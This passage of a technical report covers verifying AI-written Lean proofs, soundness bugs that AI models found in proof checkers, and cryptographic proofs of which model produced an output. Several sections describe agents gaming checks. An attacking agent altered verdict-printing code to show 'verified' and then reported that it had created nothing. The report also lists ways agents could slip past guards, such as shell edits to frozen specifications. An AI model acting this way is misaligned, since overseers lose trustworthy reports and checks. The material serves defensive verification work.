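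The trusted base now consists of the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox with the operating system under it, and the person who wrote the challenge. Kernels have had bugs, and according to the Lean Language Reference, some of these also affected Comparator when it ran without an additional checker. The manual therefore advises a stricter mode, in which several independently written kernels must all accept the proof.

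Comparator is weaker when the agent has to supply part of the statement. If the challenge is to name a number above 37 and prove that it is above 37, an answer of 38 is fine. But if the challenge is to fill in a statement S, meant to be "true" or "false", and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to S, the agent can use the conjecture as S and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Lean's developers require an additional check, possibly by a person, for every challenge with a blank of this kind.

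### Open problems with no answer key

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Comparator to test AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. There was no answer key, so a model had to submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. One problem is to find the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the paper replaced the question with three separate conjectures so that models didn't have to supply the number themselves.

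Each attempt used two containers (isolated software environments) without network connections. The model worked in the first, with full control of the command line. It could alter the copies of Lean and the problem there, but this gave it no advantage, because only the text of its proof went to the second container, which held a clean copy of Lean, the trusted statement and Comparator.

With a limit of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. One of the two results is that if you take the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of n whole numbers, the number of different primes that divide at least one of the sums must grow faster than log n. This proof took 16 hours and cost $247. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, the same model resolved three more conjectures, including one that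 Erdős first posed in 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Fifty of the conjectures came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which the pair had to translate into Lean themselves. After that, nobody had to referee the proofs. By comparison, First Proof, a benchmark with proofs in ordinary language, needed thirty experts to review 39 submissions. Machine checking also allows people to accept a proof before they understand it. Bloom has since written informal explanations of the five solutions, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand them.

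The tradeoff is that the method misses some correct arguments. A model may find one and then fail to write it in Lean, particularly if it depends on standard results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet include. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability for this reason.

### A faster, weaker check

AXLE, the cloud service that Xin and colleagues describe, is for users who need to check very large numbers of proofs. Its checker rejects proofs that use "sorry" or any axiom outside the standard three, and proofs of a theorem that differs from the requested one. It skips replaying proofs through the kernel and assumes that the kernel already checked every theorem in the file in the normal way.

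Xin and colleagues compared the two tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users. The median check took 0.97 seconds with AXLE and 95.7 seconds with Comparator. Comparator exceeded its ten-minute limit on 62 requests, and the tools agreed on all the others.

Comparator rejected 880 of the proofs, and AXLE accepted none of those, so by the 3/n rule AXLE probably wrongly accepts fewer than about 0.35% of proofs like these. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but little evidence about an adversary, who could pass AXLE's check with the short file containing the planted contradiction. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a strict checker for adversarial or external code.

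The weaker check is reasonable when a false acceptance does little harm. An agent may test dozens of drafts for one proof, and if Comparator checks the final version, wrongly accepting a bad draft wastes only some of the agent's time. AXLE also works well as a first filter. Only 58 of the 938 proofs passed both tools, so a company that ran Comparator only on the proofs AXLE had accepted would avoid nearly all of the slow checks.

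Training is a harder case, although Xin and colleagues list it among AXLE's main uses. If a model happens to find a way to plant a contradiction, training will reward it for doing so again, as happened with the stock openings that swayed the judge. A strict check of the rewarded proofs therefore seems worthwhile.

### Programs that come with proofs

An agent can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 software projects translated into Lean from real code. In a banking example, one condition is that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of zero. The proof must cover every possible account and ledger state, whereas a test would try a few.

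The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove every condition. The best one, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 of the 43 projects. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight, and newer models may well do better. The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual conditions, but a project with one unproved condition may contain a bug that violates it. For 14% of this agent's unfinished conditions, the grader rejected its work as an attempt to cheat.

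Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by changing the program. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code was correct because the specification set no requirement for speed.

Success rates are higher on smaller tasks. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7%. In the Dafny language, an automatic solver does much of the proving, so the result also depends on that solver. Breen and colleagues found that verification and ordinary tests measure different things, which is a good reason to run both.

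All of this work requires somebody to supply the specification. On *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of realistic programming tasks, agents resolved 85.0% of the tasks unaided and 95.1% when they received a correct formal specification. Asking them to write their own specification and verify the code against it brought no improvement.

### Which tasks have a formal specification

Mathematical conjectures have a specification almost by definition, once somebody has translated them faithfully into a formal language. Many software components with a precise job also have one, such as data structures, cryptographic routines, file parsers and network protocols. An older program can serve as the specification for a faster replacement if the two must always give the same output.

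Even in these areas, specifications are scarce. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that benchmarks for verified programming contain only hundreds of tasks, because writing each one takes expertise in programming, specification and proof. The paper also describes a system that automatically generates specifications for competitive programming problems, but those problems come with clear statements, which most everyday software lacks.

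Other tasks are only partly formal. Koomullil's system compares a patent claim with a product. A language model reads the documents and scores how well each element of the claim matches the product, and Lean then certifies the calculation that combines the scores. If the model misreads a data sheet, the certified total will be wrong. Koomullil compares the guarantee to that of a verified calculator. So far, Koomullil has demonstrated the system only on an invented patent claim. Some tasks, such as replying to an upset customer, involve no calculation that Lean could certify.

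The invoice is another mixed case. No proof can show that the agent read a scanned bill correctly, and the payment system can compare $4,800 with the purchase order without one. A proof is more useful for the payment software itself. The company could require a proof that the software never pays the same invoice number twice, whatever invoices arrive and in whatever order. The company would need to check that proof only once for each version of the software, not for every payment.

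## When proof checkers accept false proofs

If the company accepts a false proof about its payment software, the mistake can affect every payment until the next version. Lean's logical rules may be consistent, but the company relies on a program that applies them, and that program can have bugs. In 2026 several people, mostly with the help of AI models, found bugs that let false proofs through.

People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving False. In Lean, False is a statement that cannot be proved under the correct rules, and every other statement follows from it. A checker that accepts a proof of False will also accept a proof that two plus two is five, or that the payment software never pays an invoice twice.

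### Fermat's Last Theorem on one screen

Anthropic's complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a purported Lean proof of the same theorem that fits in a screenshot, with Lean's blue ticks beside it.

The error was in one of Lean's text-handling functions, not in the kernel. The function has a logical definition, which proofs use, and a compiled version, which runs faster. For one extreme input, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has a command that lets compiled code settle a step in a proof, so the two results together produced a contradiction. No check had compared the compiled function with its definition.

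The problem is visible in the proof's list of axioms, which includes Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that adds the compiler to the trusted base. Comparator would normally reject the proof because of this fourth axiom. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and Lean's developers fully fixed it within five days.

### Bugs in the kernel

In March 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another proof assistant, but none in Lean's official kernel. By late July, people using AI models had found false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, so finding none in March was poor evidence about what the next search would find.

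Lean's release notes describe the fixes. The last column below assumes that Comparator ran with only the official kernel.

| Version and date | What the kernel failed to check or prevent | Did the bug affect Comparator? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Undefined variables inside "opaque" definitions, whose contents other proofs cannot use | No |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The types of some arguments in nested data types | Yes |
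| 4.33.0, 10 August | Some type expressions that can turn out to mean "proposition" | Yes |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Stored answers about whether two expressions are equal, which could depend on the order of earlier comparisons | Probably |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Whether a term was a proposition, when the kernel could not simplify its type far enough to tell | Probably |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Overflow in a counter that tracks which memory is still in use | Unclear |

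Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found the bug that version 4.32.1 fixed. Exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and Lean (2026) notes that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator avoids the problem by checking an exported copy of the proof separately.

The bug that prompted version 4.32.2 is more serious because the false proof survives export. Lean's notes for 4.33.0 list another bug of this kind. They also list several bugs that did not affect Comparator, and a series of precautionary checks.

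Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three August bugs, which OpenAI's internal models helped find. The fixes first appeared in Lean 4.33.1, and the September release, 4.34.0, highlighted them. The release notes don't mention Comparator. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests, includes false proofs in exported form for two of these bugs. According to the Arena, official kernels up to version 4.33.0 accepted the false proof based on stored comparisons, and an older official kernel accepted the one for the proposition bug. Comparator checks proofs in the same exported form, so it would probably have accepted them too if it used only the official kernel. The memory bug required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

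Lean's developers point out that all three bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs people wrote in the ordinary way. They give more reason to doubt an AI agent's proof, because an agent under pressure to get its proof accepted may find an input no mathematician would write.

Version 4.33.1 also requires a newer release of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. Bugs in older GMP releases could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore includes GMP, which someone counting the kernel's lines of code could easily overlook.

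### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that an AI model had helped to produce. It contained no "sorry". Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

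Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the developers' explanation at length. The failure involved two unrelated bugs.

Lean's bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. The kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type to check these. If an argument did not appear in the auxiliary type, the kernel never checked that it had the right type. Nanoda did check such arguments, but when an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. The "disproof" put a faulty expression of this kind in an argument that Lean's kernel did not check.

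Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before the report on Lean's kernel, so the current version of nanoda rejected the "disproof". Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggests that the two discoveries came close together because models had become good enough to find bugs of this kind.

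Lean is not unusually prone to soundness bugs. Machine Logic's blog post about the case, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had them too.

### How much a second checker adds

*Lean4Lean (2024)*, which describes a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean itself, argued that Lean needed external checkers again to put its soundness on a satisfactory footing. The bugs of 2026 support this, but they also show that agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence than multiplying their error rates would suggest. If each checker independently missed one false proof in a hundred, both would miss only one in 10,000. That calculation applies to accidental errors, whereas a search for a false proof that passes both checkers needs to find only one combination of gaps, as Kumar's model did.

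Still, finding two matching bugs is harder than finding one, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the "disproof". Nanoda also rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the bug in stored comparisons. The memory bug did not affect it because it doesn't run on Lean's runtime. But it accepted the false proof based on the proposition bug, because the two checkers shared that weakness even though they were written separately.

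Shared code makes this more likely. Lean4lean, the program from the 2024 paper, derives from the official kernel and is, according to the Arena, "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean shared the Lean bug behind the Collatz case. But Lean's developers believe it did not share the proposition bug, so even a related checker can catch a false proof that an unrelated one misses.

The Arena now lists more than two dozen checkers, although some appear to be variants of the same program. According to the Arena, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects all 97 inputs that a checker must reject. These tests include known bugs from the summer, so a perfect score shows that the developers have fixed those bugs but is little evidence about undiscovered ones.

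A second check need not take much longer than the first. Kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, needs about 37 minutes for Lean's main mathematical library, compared with 34 for the official kernel. Another half-hour per version is a minor delay for payment software that changes a few times a year. But the Arena's results also show that kiota returned no verdict on a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which the official kernel accepted in 11 minutes. Requiring every checker to accept can therefore block correct proofs. The company could treat a clear rejection as final and use a third checker when one of the first two cannot handle a proof.

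### Proofs that never reached the kernel

Some false successes can occur without a kernel bug. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the "apply?" command, which searches for the next step of a proof, could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. It left a hidden "sorry" and suppressed the usual warning.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university mathematics contest. Nothing had checked whether the kernel accepted the finished theorem. The paper lists this bug among the problems that Comparator does not address. That seems too pessimistic, since Comparator replays the submitted theorem through the kernel.

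Their audit, published in June, covers five widely used benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Automated checks produced 4,833 findings. In 398 of these, a machine-checkable certificate confirmed the fault, for example with a counterexample to the theorem. The number of findings is not an error rate, because many variants repeat the same problems and some findings are false alarms.

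One faulty problem involved the smallest period of a sequence but defined "smallest" so that no number could qualify. This made its assumptions contradictory, so any conclusion followed from them. Other faults came from Lean's arithmetic, which defines a result for every operation. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). If the company stored amounts as natural numbers and required "budget minus payments is never negative", Lean could prove that condition however much the agent overspent.

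Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the problems and found that the faults had raised some scores and lowered others. Contradictory assumptions make a theorem trivial to prove, while a missing assumption can make it false and so impossible to prove.

### Checking the solver as well as the agent

Many verification tools have no small kernel. Verus, for example, verifies Rust programs by translating each condition into queries for z3, a large automatic solver. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the program. A bug in z3 or in the translation can lead Verus to accept a faulty program.

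Philipp built a system that doesn't require trusting the solver or the AI agents that write the software. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed either.

1. A person decides what to build and reviews the specification. Other agents search it for counterexamples. The system then freezes the specification, so the agents who implement it cannot change it.
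2. Agents write a reference checker in Isabelle, together with a proof that the checker accepts a certificate only if the claim is true.
3. Different agents write a faster checker in Rust. They use Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. Modified solvers attach a certificate to each answer. If z3 cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and an answer that depends on a hole fails. For most types of certificate, both checkers must accept.
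5. A trust manifest lists everything that the result still depends on. This includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust, several parsers, the specifications and the tools that enforce the rules. Another program compares the shortcuts in the code, such as "sorry", with the list and fails if they differ.

The fast checkers create a circular problem because Verus used z3 to verify them. Philipp therefore also certified every answer z3 gave during that verification, and checked the last step of the translation.

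All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a single chain of tools handled the other 16, which involve bit-level arithmetic. Checking everything took 22 minutes on a laptop, about as long as Verus had originally needed. The packages were the checkers themselves and small examples from the same project, so we can't use this result to predict how the system would do on other people's software. The system also covers answer-set programming, a method of searching for combinations that satisfy a set of rules. Both checkers accepted 15,662 answer-set proofs, and 31 other runs produced no valid proof.

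Agents wrote some 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. Humans needed to review only about 5,100 lines of specification, so much depends on those lines. Philipp describes six reviews of the specification that defined what the translated queries mean. Four found serious faults, although the system's own validation had reported full success every time. In one case, two trusted parsers divided the same text differently, and a false proof passed as both certified and validated.

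### Wrong answers from established tools

Testing against the verified checkers and other independent references found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Drat-trim, a widely used checker, read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it treated "010" as 8 instead of 10. Given the consistent statements "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false", it found a contradiction and accepted a proof that no solution existed.

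Z3 wrongly reported that a query about sets had no solution. The query was for a set B that contains 0, has all its members among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. In a security analysis, the same kind of error could hide a real attack.

A solver called Sundance failed less obviously: it ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, then produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. Philipp's verified checker was correct to accept the proof, because it did refute the problem Sundance had written down. A checker must therefore read the original problem itself and confirm that the certificate matches it. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026, and the developers of clasp, another of the solvers, fixed theirs within three days.

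### Six leaks around the checkers

Philipp also tried to get false claims through the system. The original plan used autonomous attacking agents, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop, so the final test used a fixed catalogue of planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools around them had six gaps:

- The guard on frozen specifications blocked editing tools but allowed changes through shell commands.
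- The scan for unproved shortcuts missed some types of file that the compiler included.
- The same scan examined one line at a time, so it missed a shortcut that ran over two lines.
- No tool rejected tests that could never fail, and all seven planted examples passed.
- No rule required the translation check to run. Agents ran it because their instructions told them to, and they had left out one of the three checkers.
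- The code that prints the verdict was outside the proof, and an altered version could print "verified" for a rejected certificate.

Philipp considers the last gap the most significant. The altered program still returned an error code, so software that checked the error code would have rejected the certificate, but a person reading the screen would have believed it. An attacking agent had made this change before the guardrails stopped the original test, and the agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

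After repairs, the system stopped every defect in the catalogue, but the repairs targeted exactly those defects and may not stop new variants. The guards also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that deliberately attacked them might still disable them. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so a reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent whose specification it reviews. The proofs also cover only soundness, so a checker with a hidden rule to reject certain valid certificates would still satisfy its specification. In a payment system, such a rule could block one supplier's invoices indefinitely.

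### Signs that an accepted proof deserves a second look

Any of these is a good reason to run an up-to-date, unrelated checker or to ask a person to read the statement again:

- The proof depends on an axiom outside the standard three, especially one that trusts compiled code.
- Only one checker has accepted it, or the checkers share code or predate a known soundness fix.
- The file sends definitions directly to the kernel and bypasses Lean's normal processing, as the Collatz "disproof" did.
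- A famous problem has a very short proof, and nobody can explain the idea behind it.
- Nobody can give an example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions.
- The specification, the tests or the checking tools changed while the agent was working.
- The only evidence of success is a message on the screen or the agent's own report.

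## Proving which model produced an output

The company in the invoice example probably sends the scanned bill to a hosting firm instead of running the agent's model itself. Nothing in the text it gets back identifies the model that wrote it. The firm could save money by using a smaller model, storing the model's numbers less precisely, or stopping an answer early. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers an attacker who tampers with the model's output before the user sees it, and notes that judging by the output alone is unreliable even when the output is good.

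A proof of inference addresses this problem by proving that specific weights (the numbers that make up the model), applied to a specific prompt, give specific tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the computation is multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing one.

### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a matrix product with random numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a prover claims that the product is C, which matches AB except that its last entry is 51.

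The verifier picks a random vector r. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is the product of A and B, the two always match.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | The verifier catches the error |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | The verifier misses the error |

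The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column by zero. If the verifier sets each entry of r to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, it misses this error half the time.

Choosing the entries of r from a larger set of numbers makes a miss much less likely. Proof systems work in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The simplest example is the whole numbers modulo a prime p. In a row where C is wrong, Cr differs from A(Br) by a sum such as d₁r₁ + d₂r₂, in which at least one d, say d₁, is not zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of r₁ makes the sum zero. Since r₁ is chosen at random from p values, the chance of a miss is at most 1/p.

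*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that uses a prime field with about 2.1 billion members. The system draws most of its random challenges from an extension of that field with about 2¹²⁴ members. With entries from a field that large, Freivalds' check would miss an error with a probability of about 5 in 10³⁸.

Multiplying two matrices with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns each takes about 134 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while checking the result with Freivalds' method takes about 79 million.

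The prover has to fix C before it learns r. If it knew r would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column of C. Every later step of a proof of inference has the same requirement.

### Committing to the weights

The verifier needs both matrices to run Freivalds' check. A customer of a hosting firm usually has neither the weights, which may be a trade secret, nor the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next.

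The provider therefore publishes a commitment to the weights once, before it answers any requests. In Sable and similar systems, the provider makes this commitment by expanding the weights with an error-correcting code and hashing the result into a Merkle tree. Sable turns a block of 2²³ weights into 2²⁴ coded numbers, and any two different blocks give codes that differ in more than half of their positions. If the provider later answers using different weights, they will conflict with the committed code in many positions, so the verifier can detect the change by opening a modest number of positions at random.

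Other systems, including zkLLM, use elliptic curves for their commitments. The commitment is then a sum of many points on a curve, each multiplied by a weight. These systems can produce very short proofs but depend on different mathematical assumptions.

### One round of sumcheck

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. The 50 in the example is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms.

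Label the two terms k = 0 and k = 1. The line 3 + k passes through the two numbers from A, since it gives 3 and then 4. The line 6 + 2k does the same for the 6 and 8 from B. Their product is

g(k) = (3 + k)(6 + 2k) = 18 + 12k + 2k²

The round then goes as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 50 and sends g.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 128.
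4. The verifier obtains the values of the two lines at 5, which are 8 and 16, and checks that 8 × 16 = 128.

If the prover claims that the sum is 51, the true g fails at step 2, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13k + 2k², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. At 5, this polynomial gives 133, but the two lines give 128. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a random number fails to expose the prover with a probability of at most 2/p.

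For a sum of only two terms, the protocol takes more work than adding them. For a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier labels each term with the values of n variables, each 0 or 1. In each round it replaces one variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms left. The longest sum in Sable's linear layers has 32,768 terms, so it takes 15 rounds and leaves one product to check. The chance of accepting a false sum is at most the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the size of the field. Here that bound is about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

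The verifier combines all the rows and columns with random multipliers, much as Freivalds' vector combines the columns, so it needs only one sumcheck for the whole product, rather than one for each entry of the matrix.

### From one product to a whole model

Step 4 requires the values of the two lines at the random point. The line for B comes from the weights, so the prover opens the commitment at that point to show that the value matches the committed weights. The line for A comes from the activations that the previous layer produced, so a claim about its value is a claim about that layer's output, which another sumcheck can test.

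*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, chains these steps. The protocol starts from the output and works back one layer at a time until it reaches the input, which the verifier can check. The verifier never needs the full set of activations for any layer.

A model writes its reply one token at a time, but the prover can treat the prompt and the finished reply as a single text. It then proves one pass of the model over this text, showing that each token of the reply follows from the text before it. Sable proves the whole reply this way, including the rule for when to stop. Without proof of that rule, a provider could cut off an answer and still prove that the part it returned was genuine.

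### Lookup tables for everything else

Between the matrix products, a language model applies functions that are awkward to express using only addition and multiplication. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Proof systems list the allowed input–output pairs of such a function in a public table, and the prover shows that every pair the model used is in it.

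*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001 in six combinations of model and dataset. The largest model had 1.1 billion parameters or slightly more, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

Sable uses a lookup method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the model used the values 2, 5 and 5. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs: once, twice and never. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

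1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) = 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 7)

If the model had used a 6, the left side would include 1/(Z − 6), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal for every Z. But a prover who knew that Z would be 10 could still cheat. The extra term would be 1/4, and a "count" of 3/4 for the table entry 7 also contributes 1/4. Finite fields include fractions like 3/4, so nothing rules this count out. To prevent this cheat, the prover has to commit to the counts before learning Z.

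A real table holds input-output pairs instead of single numbers, so the verifier picks another random number, β, and combines each pair into one number, input + β × output.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In all these steps, the verifier sends random numbers and the prover responds. Designers usually turn this exchange into a single certificate using a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The prover computes each number itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, and the verifier later recomputes the hashes.

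The hash has to cover every earlier message. Suppose a programmer left the polynomial out of the hash in the sumcheck example, so that the prover knew the challenge would be 5 before choosing what to send. It could claim a sum of 51 and send

18 + 12k + 2k² − (k − 5)/9

The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 51, and its value at 5 is 128, so it passes both checks.

Even with a correct hash, the prover can make many attempts in private. It can change some detail of its messages, compute new challenges and check whether they let a false claim through. Computing Q hashes can multiply its chance of success by up to Q. Solberg gives a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's interactive proof, which already accounts for a puzzle the prover must solve as part of the proof. After 2⁶⁰ hashes, the bound on the prover's chance of success would be 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

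Models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so a provider that picked the random numbers could also influence the answer by running the genuine model repeatedly until it liked the result. Sable instead computes these numbers from the prompt, the sampling settings, the commitment to the weights and a number that the client supplies. A provider can still refuse to answer and hope that the client tries again with a new number, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

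### Which arithmetic the proof covers

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests the server handles at once. One such difference may change a token, and every later token depends on that token.

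Proof systems need a computation with exactly one right answer, so most of them produce proofs for an integer version of the model. Sable specifies how to round every intermediate number, how to break ties and how to sample. The company then has to use this integer version, because a proof about it is not reliable evidence about a floating-point model running beside it.

The integer version of a model can differ noticeably from the original. On a standard text collection, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Many of the differences could be between equally good words, so the loss in quality may be smaller than it sounds. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. A company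 that wants proofs should test the integer version on its own invoices rather than rely on the original's published scores.

An integer version may also have no output for some inputs. If an intermediate number leaves its permitted range, Sable's function is undefined and an honest prover must stop. The payment system needs another way to handle those invoices, such as sending them to a clerk.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the provider's floating-point model unchanged. The prover shows that each operation in a random sample came close enough to the exact result, with a tolerance set for each type of operation. The paper also identifies a privacy problem with integer versions of the model. If a proof fails whenever the integer and floating-point models disagree, its success or failure depends on the model's hidden activations, so a customer who sends enough requests could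 learn something about them.

But the tolerance weakens the guarantee. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch coarse cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, and stricter settings cost more. The prototype is also at an earlier stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

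### What the proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a November survey of proving costs, collects published figures for many systems. The speeds below for zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Attestable come from it, some converted to tokens per second. They are only a rough guide because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ.

| System | Date | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
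| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | one A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | 1.5 | CPU server |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million) | 2.9 | CPU server |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 1.4 | CPU server |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 53 | one H100 GPU |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 44 | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
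| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | about 110 | one H100 GPU |

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that zkLLM covered only specific parts of inference, such as softmax, and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve proves every token of a reply, and it reached about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and 1,855 a minute when several machines shared the work. Verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

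Those are very small models by current standards. Judgements from as late as May 2026 that large language models were out of reach were reasonable then and are now out of date. Some researchers had looked for ways around the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), from February, proposed protocols with weaker guarantees, one of which was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. (A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.)

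The start-up Attestable announced its result in August. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company described its benchmarks as alpha results and listed two temporary limits: a 16,000-token window and integer arithmetic for the matrix products. Sable's code and the scripts for every measurement are public, so outsiders can test its claims more easily.

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, handles the largest model in the table, Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the prover works only on those in use, about 17 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one previous proof existed for Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve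 needs about nine seconds for the same number.

That speed requires processing requests in batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes about 220 seconds, and 17 tokens per second for a single request. A single request of 1,024 tokens, the maximum, would therefore take about a minute. Many agents' instructions alone exceed that maximum.

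FlashProve's 110 tokens per second and Sable's 44 measure somewhat different services. Under FlashProve's default policy, according to Solberg, a proof covers a window of text but checks only one output token, the most likely one to come next. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that has been cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

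#### The slowdown over plain inference

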